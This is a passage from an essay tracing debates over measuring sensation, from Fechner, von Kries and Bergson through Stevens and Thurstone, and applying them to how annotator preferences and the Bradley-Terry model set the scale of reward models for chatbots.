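This usual account is not quite fair to Fechner. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) shows that neither of his two derivations of the law uses just noticeable differences. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Fechner starts from the principle that a difference in sensation stays the same as long as the ratio of the stimuli stays the same. He combines this with the rule that very small changes in sensation are proportional to very small changes in the stimulus, which gives $dS = K\,dR/R$. He then integrates this equation, but points out that the equation itself does not yet measure sensation.

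His other derivation, which later psychologists forgot, needs no calculus. Write $D(a,b)$ for how different two stimuli seem, and suppose that this depends only on their ratio, so $D(a,b) = F(b/a)$ for some function $F$. Suppose also that differences add up along the scale, so $D(a,c) = D(a,b) + D(b,c)$. Then

$$F\!\left(\frac{b}{a}\right) + F\!\left(\frac{c}{b}\right) = F\!\left(\frac{c}{a}\right)$$

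Doubling a weight twice quadruples it, for example, so a factor of 4 must seem twice as big a difference as a factor of 2. Under mild conditions, only logarithms have this property, so $F(x) = K\log x$.

Dzhafarov and Colonius successfully defend Fechner against the long-standing charge that his mathematics was faulty. They also point out that Weber's law, the equality of just noticeable differences, and the principle about ratios are logically independent, so any one could be true while the other two were false. Weber's law describes how often people give one answer rather than another. Both routes to Fechner's logarithmic law need a further premise about how different two stimuli feel, which detection experiments do not supply.

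### Von Kries and the boring conversation

In 1882 the German physiologist Johannes von Kries argued in *Ueber die Messung intensiver Grössen und über das sogenannte psychophysische Gesetz* (on measuring intensive magnitudes and the so-called psychophysical law) that this further premise isn't a factual claim. He held that calling two different steps on a scale of intensity equal has no meaning until someone defines "equal". Physicists define it by reducing the intensities they measure to counts, lengths and times. Population density, for example, poses no problem because it consists of a number of people and an area. He thought any such rule for sensations would be an arbitrary convention, so the debate over whether sensation follows the logarithm of the stimulus was an empty dispute over words.

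Von Kries's best example compares two claims. The claim that the Earth has exactly 100 kilograms of liquid water has a definite meaning, so it can be false, and it is. The claim that one conversation is ten times as boring as another is neither true nor false, because nobody has given it a meaning. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first laboratory of experimental psychology, had answered another critic's similar example by saying that physicists can't count the drops in the ocean either. Von Kries replied that the comparison fails because the ocean does have some number of drops, however hard they are to count.

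He granted that experimenters might find approximate standards for feelings, and he rejected the objection that people can compare sensations only with other sensations, because all measurement compares like with like. His argument did not depend on feelings being private or lacking a fixed standard.

If nothing could ever count in favour of one version of step 3 over the other, the objection would be right, and the choice between them would be only a choice of words. But von Kries's own remark about electricity suggests that a convention can raise a factual question. Physicists had three ways of determining the strength of a current, and it was arbitrary which one they took as the definition. Once they had chosen one, whether it agreed with the other two was a matter of fact. In the same way, a psychologist could define equal steps by just noticeable differences and then find out whether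 people who compare large differences directly also judge those steps to be equal.

### Bergson's argument

The French philosopher Henri Bergson went further and denied that feelings come in amounts at all. Bergson, in *Time and Free Will* (1889), opposed both Fechner and those critics of Fechner who thought that one sensation could be stronger than another but not measurably so. His argument can be put in five steps:

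1. One thing is greater than another only if it contains the other and something more.
2. A stronger feeling does not contain a weaker one, but differs from it in quality.
3. So a stronger feeling is not a greater quantity of the same feeling.
4. When people call a feeling greater, they read into it the size of its cause or the extent of the body's reaction.
5. So a number for a feeling really measures the cause or the reaction, or else it is a convention.

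The first premise is drawn from numbers and bodies in space, and it fits them well, but it doesn't fit everything that has degrees. Diamond is harder than quartz because it scratches quartz, not because it contains quartz. A bath at 40 °C doesn't contain a bath at 30 °C either. Philosophers of Bergson's time used the term "intensive magnitude" for things that can be greater or less without having parts. Protevi's *Chapter 1 of Time and Free Will* outlines Bergson's reply, which is that comparing quantities requires extension, so a quantity without extension is a contradiction. This repeats the first premise without giving a new reason to believe it.

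Bergson rules out a purely ordinal scale of feeling because he thinks that once we admit that a thing can increase, it is natural to ask by how much. He concludes that sensation is either pure quality or something we ought to try to measure. The question may well be natural, but it need not have an answer. The Mohs scale, for example, orders minerals by which can scratch which, and that order doesn't determine how much harder one mineral is than another.

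The second premise is much more convincing. Bergson asks the reader to hold a pin in the right hand and prick the left hand more and more deeply. The reader feels first a tickle, then a touch, then a prick, then a pain at one point, and finally a pain that spreads. These seem to be different sensations, not increasing amounts of the same one. William James made the same point in 1890 with colours and lights. Looking inward, he found that the feeling of pink is not part of the feeling of scarlet, and that the light of an electric arc does not seem to contain the light of a tallow candle.

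This is a good objection to step 4 of Fechner's procedure, which makes each sensation a sum of smaller ones, but it doesn't rule out a scale of differences. Scarlet may not contain pink, but the gap between pink and scarlet could still contain the gap between pink and an intermediate red. Bergson anticipated this reply and denied that experience contains any such gap. He argued that when a light grows brighter, a person has one state and then another, and the interval between them exists only in thought. If so, nothing in experience would make people's judgements about the sizes of intervals consistent. Experiments can check whether those judgements are consistent.

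Bergson's fourth step explains why people go wrong, and he supports it with some good observations. In the pin example, he thinks we transfer the growing effort of the right hand into the sensation of the left. If someone tells you that an empty basket is full of scrap iron, you nearly lose your balance when you lift it, because your muscles have prepared for the weight. But he also insists that we usually judge the intensity of a feeling without knowing the size of its cause. For example, we know that losing a tooth hurts more than losing a hair without knowing anything about the forces involved.

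He therefore turns to the body's reaction to explain pain. He suggests that a growing pain resembles a symphony in which more and more instruments join, and that we judge its intensity by how much of the body takes part. This description damages his argument, because a pain in the hand, arm and chest involves everything that a pain in the hand and arm does, and something more, which is what the first premise required. Bergson could answer that these are many sensations, not one that has grown, but there would still be a sense in which one pain is greater than another.

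His discussion of pleasure was shorter and closer to the subject of reward. He asked what a greater pleasure could be except one that is preferred, and he explained preference as the body's inclination towards one of two things. On that view, comparing two pleasures gives only their order.

The argument's first premise is false, so it doesn't establish that feelings can't be more or less intense. But Bergson's criticism of Fechner's unit still stands, because it doesn't depend on that premise. He asked why the moment when a person notices a change should count as an arithmetical difference, let alone one equal to all the others. He called Fechner's project circular, because Fechner's postulate needs experimental support but the experiments measure sensation only if the postulate is true.

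Thermometers once posed a similar problem of circularity, because checking that mercury expands evenly with temperature requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how physicists solved it. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type but different construction and rejected types whose readings disagreed, which required no prior measure of temperature. This kind of circularity therefore does not by itself make measurement impossible. But Regnault could place two thermometers in the same bath, while researchers cannot ensure that two people have the same feeling, so checks on felt intensity have to come mainly from the consistency of one person's judgements.

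### Judging the distance between sensations

Two Belgian scientists, Joseph Plateau and Joseph Delboeuf, developed a method that relies on judgments of equal contrast instead of barely noticeable changes. Delboeuf showed an observer three concentric rings in different greys. He kept two of them fixed and altered the third until the observer reported that the middle grey looked equally far from the other two. If each of these contrasts counts as 1, the contrast between the lightest and darkest greys counts as 2. An experimenter can repeat the procedure to build a scale of equal steps.

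Fechner relied heavily on this method in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887). He also cited astronomers, who had long sorted stars by eye into classes of magnitude separated by steps in brightness that looked equal. When instruments later measured the starlight, these steps turned out to match equal ratios of measured brightness, as Weber's law would suggest. Fechner thought this match would be very unlikely if the astronomers had drawn the classes arbitrarily.

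He also made his claim much easier to defend by limiting it. Even if nobody could measure sensations themselves, he wrote, measuring the differences between them would be enough to show that mental measurement is possible. In Stevens's terms, this is a claim to an interval scale, and James's point about pink and scarlet does not apply to it.

The results fit Fechner's law less well than he had hoped. If two lights have brightnesses of 1 and 100, his law puts the midpoint at 10 (the geometric mean), while a sensation proportional to brightness would put it at 50.5 (the arithmetic mean). Delboeuf's observers chose the geometric mean over a certain range. Alfred Lehmann and then Neiglick, working in Wundt's laboratory, found that neighbouring greys altered one another's appearance so much that Delboeuf's results were inconclusive. Julius Merkel repeated the experiments and got midpoints that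 matched neither mean but were nearer the arithmetic one. The stars didn't fit perfectly either, because later measurements showed the ratio between neighbouring classes shrinking steadily along the scale. Bergson pointed out the scatter in Delboeuf's own tables, where the settings for small contrasts differed by as little as 3 degrees and those for large contrasts by as much as 94.

Bergson had another explanation for the judgements that did agree. He suggested that an observer who has seen many greys roughly counts the familiar shades between two of them, and calls two contrasts equal when the counts match. Matching counts would not show that the steps from shade to shade are equal amounts of anything.

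Fechner dismissed such doubts. He argued that if the differences from A to B and from B to C are equal, the difference from A to C is by definition twice either of them. This is true of numbers, but the axiom on adjacent gaps showed that it may not hold for people's judgements. An experimenter could check this with the greys by asking an observer for the midpoint B between A and C, then the midpoint D between A and B, the midpoint E between B and C, and finally the midpoint between D and E. If the judgements reflect distances on any scale, the last answer has to be B again. For instance, if A is at 0 and C is at 8, then B is at 4, D at 2 and E at 6, so the last midpoint is also at 4. An observer who reliably picks some other grey has no such scale. Because someone could fail this test, the claim that a person's judged distances form a scale is a factual one. Passing would not prove to Bergson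 that the steps lie in the sensation itself, but it would show that the judgements have more structure than a ranking.

### Asking for the number directly

*Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* lists five kinds of judgment that an experimenter can ask an observer to make: classification, order, intervals, ratios and magnitudes. Delboeuf asked observers to judge intervals, while Stevens, whose loudness scale had divided the British committee, asked them to judge magnitudes. In a typical experiment, the observer hears a tone and is told that its loudness is 10. The observer then gives each later tone a number in proportion to how loud it seems, so one that sounds twice as loud gets 20.

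Averages of these estimates lie close to a power law,

$$S = k R^{\,n}$$

where the exponent $n$ depends on the kind of sensation. Stevens's published values include these:

| Sensation | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Loudness, by sound pressure | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Visual length | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Heaviness of lifted weights | 1.45 | 2.7 |
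| Electric shock through the fingers | 3.5 | 11.3 |

A power law differs greatly from Fechner's law. For lights of intensity 1, 10 and 100, Fechner's law predicts that sensation rises by the same amount at each step. A power law with an exponent of 0.33 predicts sensations of 1, 2.1 and 4.6, so the second rise is more than twice the first. The exponents for weight and shock depart even further from a logarithm, because people's estimates grow faster than the stimulus.

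This all depends on whether people use numbers in proportion to what they feel. Stevens tried to avoid the problem by having observers match the strength of two different kinds of sensation instead of giving numbers. For example, they might adjust a sound until it seemed as loud as a light was bright. The exponents above predict that making the light four times as intense should require about twice the sound pressure, and matches of this sort broadly agreed with the predictions.

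The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't favour the power law over Fechner's. If loudness is $k_1 \log P$ and brightness is $k_2 \log L$, with $P$ and $L$ measured from their thresholds, then setting the two equal gives

$$P = L^{\,k_2/k_1}$$

which is again a power of the light. More generally, any monotone transformation applied to both sensations leaves every match where it was. The matches show which sounds go with which lights, and they are evidence that people can compare strengths across the senses. They don't show how large the steps are, and for that Stevens still needs to trust the numbers.

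In 1972, Luce, who co-wrote *Foundations of Measurement*, proposed a more modest interpretation of such results. He treated the person as a measuring device whose units have no fixed relation to physical ones. Physical units are tied together by laws, so once we choose units for mass and length, the unit of density follows. No such law fixes a unit of loudness, and the exponent relating loudness to sound pressure differs from one person to another. Suppose one listener has an exponent of 0.5 and another 0.7. When the sound pressure quadruples, the first reports that the sound is twice as loud and the second that it is 2.6 times as loud. Both may be consistent, and no physical measurement could show that one of them is right.

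A device like this can still be useful. If a listener's responses are stable, an experimenter can work out from them which sounds the listener heard, just as one can use a kitchen scale with oddly spaced marks after learning what weights they correspond to. But identifying the sound doesn't measure the feeling, because the experimenter can calibrate the listener against an independent measure of sound pressure but has no independent measure of the loudness the listener experiences. There is usually no equivalent of sound pressure for the quality of a chatbot's answers.

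### What an annotator's label reports

These objections apply to reward labels only if the labels record feelings. Many don't, because the annotators are told to judge which of two answers is better, and by how much, rather than to describe their own state of mind.

Strong feelings and important differences often go together, but neither is a measure of the other. A tired doctor comparing pairs of medical answers might feel nothing in particular when one answer recommends double the safe dose of a drug, yet grade the other as much better. In the next pair, she might find one answer's jaunty tone infuriating, but grade the other as only slightly better because the content is the same. Both grades are sensible as judgements of importance, though they would be wrong as reports of how strongly she felt.

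James similarly argued against Fechner that an experiment on weights records judgements that a sensation has grown, and that a judgement about a bigger difference is not itself a bigger mental thing. If anything, the smallest differences take the most effort to judge. The doctor can likewise judge that a difference is enormous without having an enormous experience.

A judgement of importance can also be checked against facts outside the person who makes it. If the doctor overlooked the dose, her grade is mistaken and a colleague can explain why, but the colleague has no comparable way to correct her about how annoyed she was. Sometimes judgements of importance even meet Bergson's condition that the greater contain the lesser, because one answer may have all the errors of another and one more.

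None of this makes importance cardinal. In most pairs the faults differ in kind, with a factual error on one side and a rude phrase on the other, so counting them isn't enough. As with von Kries's question, we have to say what it means for two improvements to be equally important. Here it is reasonable to define importance by trade-offs. Two improvements are equally important to an annotator who would give up either one to keep the other. One improvement is at least twice as important as another if the annotator would give up two separate improvements of the other kind to keep it. This is a convention, but unlike the one about boring conversations, it allows statements made under it to be false. It also makes assumptions, particularly that the second of the two smaller improvements matters as much as the first, and annotators might make trades that no set of numbers fits.

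Luce's point about units also applies to these judgements. One annotator may reserve "much better" for cases where the other answer could injure someone, while another uses it for any clear improvement. Even if each is consistent, training that pools their grades will treat two different amounts of improvement as the same. Instructions can narrow the difference by tying grades to consequences, for instance by reserving the top grade for cases where the worse answer contains an error that would change a medical decision. Such a rule is harder to write for a feeling, because no one can point to an example that everyone feels to the same degree.

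Some labels do report feelings, and the old objections apply fully to these. A developer might ask people how funny a joke was, how comforting they found a reply, or how distressing a story was to read. Happiness surveys face the same problem. A developer might also ask users how boring a chatbot was, and boredom was von Kries's own example. People can presumably say which of two conversations bored them more. Some may also be able to compare the gaps between several conversations consistently, which would support Fechner's more limited claim for each of them separately. To say that a new version of the chatbot is half as boring for its users, the developer would also need a zero point and a unit that all the users share.

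In a single dataset, the same label can describe the strength of a feeling or the size of a risk. For a pair of jokes, "slightly better" may mean that one amused the annotator a little more, while for a pair of answers about medicines it may mean that one carries a slightly lower risk of harm. A training method that assigns the same number to both labels treats the difference in amusement as equal to the difference in risk, although neither annotator compared the two.

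## Reading strength from how often people choose

When annotators mean different things by "much better," a developer can count how often they choose each answer instead of asking them for grades. An answer that beats another 99 times in 100 seems further ahead than one that wins 60 times in 100. Training a reward model on plain comparisons relies on this idea, because the Bradley-Terry model converts choice rates into gaps between scores. Psychologists developed the idea a century ago to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as how good someone's handwriting is.

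### Turning confusion into distance

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves. A teacher who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions may sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that a specimen does not look equally good every time. Its apparent excellence varies around a typical value, $S$, with a standard deviation, $\sigma$, that he called its discriminal dispersion. The teacher picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. If the typical values are far apart compared with the variation, the better specimen nearly always wins. If they are close, she often confuses the two, so the rate of confusion indicates the distance:

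$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the choice rate expressed in standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 75 per cent becomes 0.67. The correlation $r$ accounts for effects such as a generous mood, which makes both specimens look better at once. In the simplest version, Thurstone's Case V, all specimens vary equally and independently. With their common $\sigma$ as the unit, the formula simplifies to $S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$, and a specimen chosen over another 75 per cent of the time scores 0.95 units higher.

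For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes variation in apparent excellence follow a normal curve. He did not claim to have discovered that it does. The definition can fail, because a spacing that makes one specimen's variation normal might not do the same for the next. So although it resembles the arbitrary conventions that von Kries complained about, it can be tested. Thurstone admitted that he had no experimental proof that only the normal curve gives consistent results, which he thought would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

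A close fit to the data is not proof either. Revelle, a psychologist who wrote a program for Thurstone's method, warns in its manual that even 100 random rankings fit almost perfectly. In random rankings, every item beats every other about half the time, so a program can predict the rates very well by giving all the items nearly the same value.

Under Thurstone's formula, equal choice rates mean equal gaps only when the dispersions are equal. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, from the same year, he imagined judges who agree closely about specimen A, less about B and least about C. If their dispersions are 4, 6 and 9 and their typical values are 0, 4 and 10, B beats A 71 per cent of the time and C beats B just as often, although the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Treating just noticeable differences as equal steps also requires assuming equal dispersions.

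### The logistic curve

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that is easier to calculate. Each item has a positive strength $\pi$, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the pair:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}$$

An item with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. If we write each strength as $\pi = e^{r}$, the chance that item $a$ beats item $b$ becomes a logistic function of the difference $r_a - r_b$, which is the form reward models use. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition among the main applications.

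*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments that lead to this formula and adds one of its own. It defines a measure of simplicity for models of paired comparison and shows that Bradley-Terry is the simplest under plausible constraints. That is a good reason to try the formula first, but it doesn't guarantee that people's choices follow it.

### What a reward model assumes

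Bradley and Terry's formula concerns items that meet many times, like football teams. Sun and colleagues ask what has to be true of annotators for the same formula to describe their choices between chatbot responses, and state three assumptions:

1. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed true score, $r(x,y)$.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias, $b$, to the score of each response and always picks the response with the higher total.
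3. The difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair.

The formula follows in two steps. An annotator picks the first response if $r_1 + b_1 > r_2 + b_2$, which is the same as $b_2 - b_1 < r_1 - r_2$. The chance that a standard logistic variable falls below $t$ is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, so

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

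Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's curve. In both versions, the spread of the biases sets the unit, so a gap of 2 is twice a certain amount of disagreement among annotators. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the scores contain no bias and the outcome of each comparison is random. The formula therefore fits both annotators who each have firm opinions and annotators who are individually undecided.

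Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the largest value into the smallest, which gives the loss that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

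If the model gives both responses the same score, the loss for that comparison is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 if the chosen response scores 2.2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.30 if it scores 2.2 lower. When 75 of 100 annotators choose the same response, the average loss is lowest when that response scores $\log(75/25) = 1.10$ higher. If the gap grows further, the loss increases more on the 25 comparisons that went the other way than it decreases on the other 75.

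### How much the curve matters

The choice of curve affects the sizes of the gaps, especially when people nearly always choose the same response.

| Choice rate | Logistic gap | Compared with the gap at 75% | Normal gap, in standard deviations | Compared with the gap at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.0 | 1.28 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.2 | 2.33 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 6.3 | 3.09 | 4.6 |

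Comparison data cannot easily settle whether the gap at 99 per cent is 4.2 or 3.4 times the gap at 75 per cent. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ 75 per cent of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 75 per cent of the time. Adding the two gaps gives a predicted win rate for $a$ over $c$ of 90 per cent under the logistic curve and 91 per cent under the normal curve. Even if both 75 per cent rates were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of $a$ with $c$ to bring the margin of error (two standard errors) down to the size of that difference.

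The two curves' predictions differ more when responses are further apart in quality. If five responses are ranked so that each beats the next 75 per cent of the time, the logistic curve predicts that the worst will beat the best about 12 times in 1,000, and the normal curve predicts between 3 and 4 times. Careless clicks could easily cause a dozen upsets in 1,000, so mistakes most affect the comparisons that best distinguish the curves.

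### Building the scale without choosing a curve

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which choice rates fix an interval scale without anyone having to pick a curve. He needed the rates only to put the gaps in order. If $P(a,b)$ is the chance that a person chooses $a$ over $b$, the scores $u$ must satisfy

$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \iff u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$$

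This is difference measurement again, but it uses choice rates to rank preferences by strength instead of asking the annotator which of two is stronger.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out Debreu's conditions. The central one is the quadruple condition:

$$\text{if } P(a,b) \ge P(c,d), \text{ then } P(a,c) \ge P(b,d)$$

If scores rank the gaps correctly and $a$ beats $b$ at least as often as $c$ beats $d$, then $a$ must beat $c$ at least as often as $b$ beats $d$. This is because adding $u(b) - u(c)$ to both sides of $u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$ gives $u(a) - u(c) \ge u(b) - u(d)$. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ 80 per cent of the time and $c$ beats $d$ 70 per cent. If $a$ beats $c$ only 60 per cent of the time while $b$ beats $d$ 75 per cent, no scores can reproduce the order of the rates, whatever curve relates score gaps to rates.

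The other two conditions rule out gaps and jumps. If one option beats $a$ at a high rate and another beats it at a low rate, then for every rate in between, some option must beat $a$ at exactly that rate. $P(x,z)$ must also change continuously with $P(x,y)$ and $P(y,z)$. When all three conditions hold and no choice is completely certain, the scores exist and are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

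Researchers can measure the gaps between options by finding midpoints. If $a$ beats $b$ exactly as often as $b$ beats $c$, then $b$ lies halfway between $a$ and $c$, whether the curve relating choice rates to gaps is logistic, normal or any other curve that rises with the gap. Repeating the procedure gives quarters and eighths. Once the scale is complete, researchers can plot choice rates against gaps to find the curve's shape, so they don't have to assume it.

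This result was awkward for economists. At the start of the twentieth century they had learned to do demand theory without measurable utility, and most had come to believe that choices reveal only the order of people's preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) review Patrick Suppes's work on cardinal utility, including its use of choice rates, and cautiously defend the possibility of basing cardinal utility on choice.

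The conditions are testable, though demanding. Davidson and Marschak tested a consequence of the quadruple condition, rather than the condition itself, with people choosing between wagers. The consequence is that if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each at least half the time, then $a$ must beat $c$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 75 and 60 per cent, $a$ must beat $c$ at least 75 per cent of the time. But even perfect results would leave open whether the scale measures how much people care, because Debreu's definition makes a gap larger when people choose more consistently, and their consistency may not reflect how much they care.

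### A typo and a dangerous dose

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this doubt by comparing an obvious spelling mistake with dangerously wrong health advice. If people choose the better response 99 per cent of the time in each case, the Bradley-Terry gap is 4.60 in both, even though the health advice could do far more harm.

A defender of choice rates can reply that a third comparison would expose the problem. Suppose annotators compare three answers to the same medical question: one with a safe dose and no typo, one with a safe dose and a typo, and one with a dangerous dose and no typo. If the first beats each of the others 99 per cent of the time, the other two must have the same score, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. Almost all annotators will surely choose the typo over the dangerous dose, so a developer who collects that comparison will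 learn that the dose matters more than the spelling and that no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three rates.

This reply works only when both errors can occur in answers to the same prompt. If the typo is in a poem and the dangerous dose is in a medical answer, the developer would have to ask annotators to choose between a chatbot that makes the spelling mistake and one that makes the medical mistake. Annotators would then be judging importance directly, and their choice would not depend on how easily people notice each error.

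### Unanimous choices

The problem gets worse when everyone agrees, because the logistic curve approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so a response that always wins needs an infinite reward gap over its rival. Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. During training, the loss for a unanimous pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and no finite gap minimises it. In the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty, an infinite gap would reduce the losing response's probability to zero, whatever the weight of the penalty.

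Psychologists had long known the limits of using how often people confuse two things to infer how far apart those things are. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage that differences noticed equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". In their example, a person will always take six cents over five cents and a large sum over nothing. If equal choice rates meant equal differences in value, one extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum.

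In practice the gap stays finite, because networks change gradually and developers eventually stop training. Standard statistical corrections, such as adding half a vote to each side, also keep it finite. With that correction, a response that wins 10 votes out of 10 leads by $\log(10.5/0.5) = 3.0$, and one that wins 100 out of 100 leads by 5.3. These are sensible estimates of choice rates, but the size of the gap depends partly on how many annotators the developer hired.

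Thurstone advised giving extreme choice rates less weight and building scales from specimens that people sometimes confuse. Two responses that nobody confuses can be linked through a chain of intermediate ones, each beating the next perhaps 70 per cent of the time. This is practical for handwriting, where quality varies gradually. It is harder when one response recommends a correct dose and the other a fatal one, because people who know the subject may not confuse any neighbouring responses in the chain.

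### Pairs that nobody compares twice

All of this assumes that we know the choice rates. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model, ranking chatbots and training reward models. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers, 130 models received more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each took part in over 26,000. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. A typical reward dataset with $N$ responses has only $N/2$, because each response appears in a single comparison.

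One comparison gives a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, and Whitfill and Slocum conclude that nobody can recover the true rate from it. This is correct for a pair taken on its own, but a reward model predicts scores from features of the text instead of estimating each response's score separately. Sports analysts do the same when they predict a new team's strength from its players. The statistician Springall proposed such a version of the Bradley-Terry model in 1973. *Bradley Terry model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, explains that he made the logarithm of each strength a weighted sum of measured variables.

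Suppose a reward model counts only factual errors. Annotators see 1,000 different pairs in which one response has exactly one more error than the other, and they choose the more accurate response 900 times. The loss is lowest when each error subtracts $\log(900/100) = 2.20$ points from the reward. Each pair was compared only once, but similar pairs served the same purpose as repeated comparisons of one pair.

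Sun and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for neural networks. As the number of comparisons grows, the predicted choice rates approach the true ones, provided that the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the features, and training comes close enough to the best fit. The gaps between scores therefore depend on which pairs are similar in the network's features. The simple model above subtracts 2.20 points for either a wrong date in a history answer or a wrong dose, because it has no feature that distinguishes them. A larger network has many more features, but "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" are still very similar text.

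### Differences that people miss

Near-even choices are ambiguous too. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are almost equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is difficult to see. A fluent answer with a subtle medical mistake may win half its comparisons against a correct one, and the Bradley-Terry model would then score the two as equal.

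Xing describes the log odds of a choice, $\ell$, with three quantities:

$$\ell = d + m\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after thinking carefully, and $m$ is how much attention the annotator gives it. The default $d$ covers everything else that affects the choice, such as the order of the responses or their formatting. If $d = 0$, a tiny difference of 0.2 with full attention ($m = 1$) and a large difference of 4 with little attention ($m = 0.05$) both produce log odds of 0.2, or a choice rate of 55 per cent. Attention only changes the unit in which differences are measured if it is the same for every comparison, but when it varies from pair to pair, each difference is measured in a different unit.

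There is a way to detect some of this variation. Log odds fit a set of Bradley-Terry scores if and only if they add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons:

$$\ell_{ab} + \ell_{bc} + \ell_{ca} = 0$$

The same must hold for longer cycles, just as a walker's climbs and descents must cancel on a loop that ends where it began. The comparison of the typo with the dangerous dose fails this test.

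Xing's own example shows that a failure can even corrupt the ranking. Three responses have true rewards of $A = 2$, $B = 1$ and $C = 0$, and annotators choose the better one more often than not in every pair:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Observed choice rate | Rate predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
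| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The log odds around the cycle sum to $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$ rather than zero, so no scores fit exactly. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The training procedure ranks B first because B's advantage over C is so easy to see, even though a majority vote would put A first.

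Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice rates exactly, so neither more data nor a better network would help. Even if all the defaults are zero, choices alone fix only the order of the responses, because a different attention level can offset a larger or smaller gap between their rewards. For example, a choice rate of 75 per cent gives log odds of 1.10, which could come from a gap of 1.1 with attention of 1, or from a gap of 11 with attention of 0.1.

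The proof depends on allowing attention to vary freely. Thurstone faced a similar problem with specimens that differ in dispersion, and his *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a way to estimate the dispersions and decide whether they can be treated as equal. This is possible because each dispersion belongs to one specimen and affects every comparison that includes it. Five specimens give ten pairs, and so ten equations, for nine unknowns. But if each pair has its own unknown, every new equation adds another unknown. Thurstone met this obstacle with the correlation $r$, called the general problem insoluble, and assumed that $r$ was the same for every pair. A developer who wants to recover gaps from choices has to make a similar assumption about attention.

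Two sets of real data suggest how far such assumptions hold. Xing applied the cycle test to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in log odds was cyclic, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance ($p = 0.008$). So no single score per model explains the votes exactly, although the misfit is small. The evidence for cycles was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). Xing notes that mixing different prompts and voters could create cycles even if every voter paid attention. Passing the test would not have shown that the scores measured quality, because the effect of a consistent preference for confident answers also adds up to zero around every cycle.

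In the other dataset, from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Here the true gaps are known, and choice rates did follow them. On average, the log odds of a correct choice rose by 1.14 for each step in the gap, but individual figures ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At those values, the least sensitive person is right 79 per cent of the time when the gap is three steps, while the most sensitive is right 94 per cent of the time when it is only one. Choice rates can therefore rank the gaps for one person doing one task, but they can be badly misleading when a dataset combines different people's answers to different pairs.

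### Agreement between people

Reward datasets nearly always combine judgments from several people. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, no annotator is undecided, so a rate of 75 per cent means that three quarters of annotators prefer the first response. The calculation does not include how strongly they prefer it. If everyone mildly prefers one joke to another, the reward gap is infinite. If half the annotators strongly prefer one answer to a political question and the other half strongly prefer its rival, the gap is zero.

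Thurstone's Case II replaces one person who judges a pair hundreds of times with a group whose members each judge it once. He saw that this required a further assumption. He was fairly confident that the assumption held for lifted weights and less certain about handwriting or English composition, where he thought it was safe if the group was "not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

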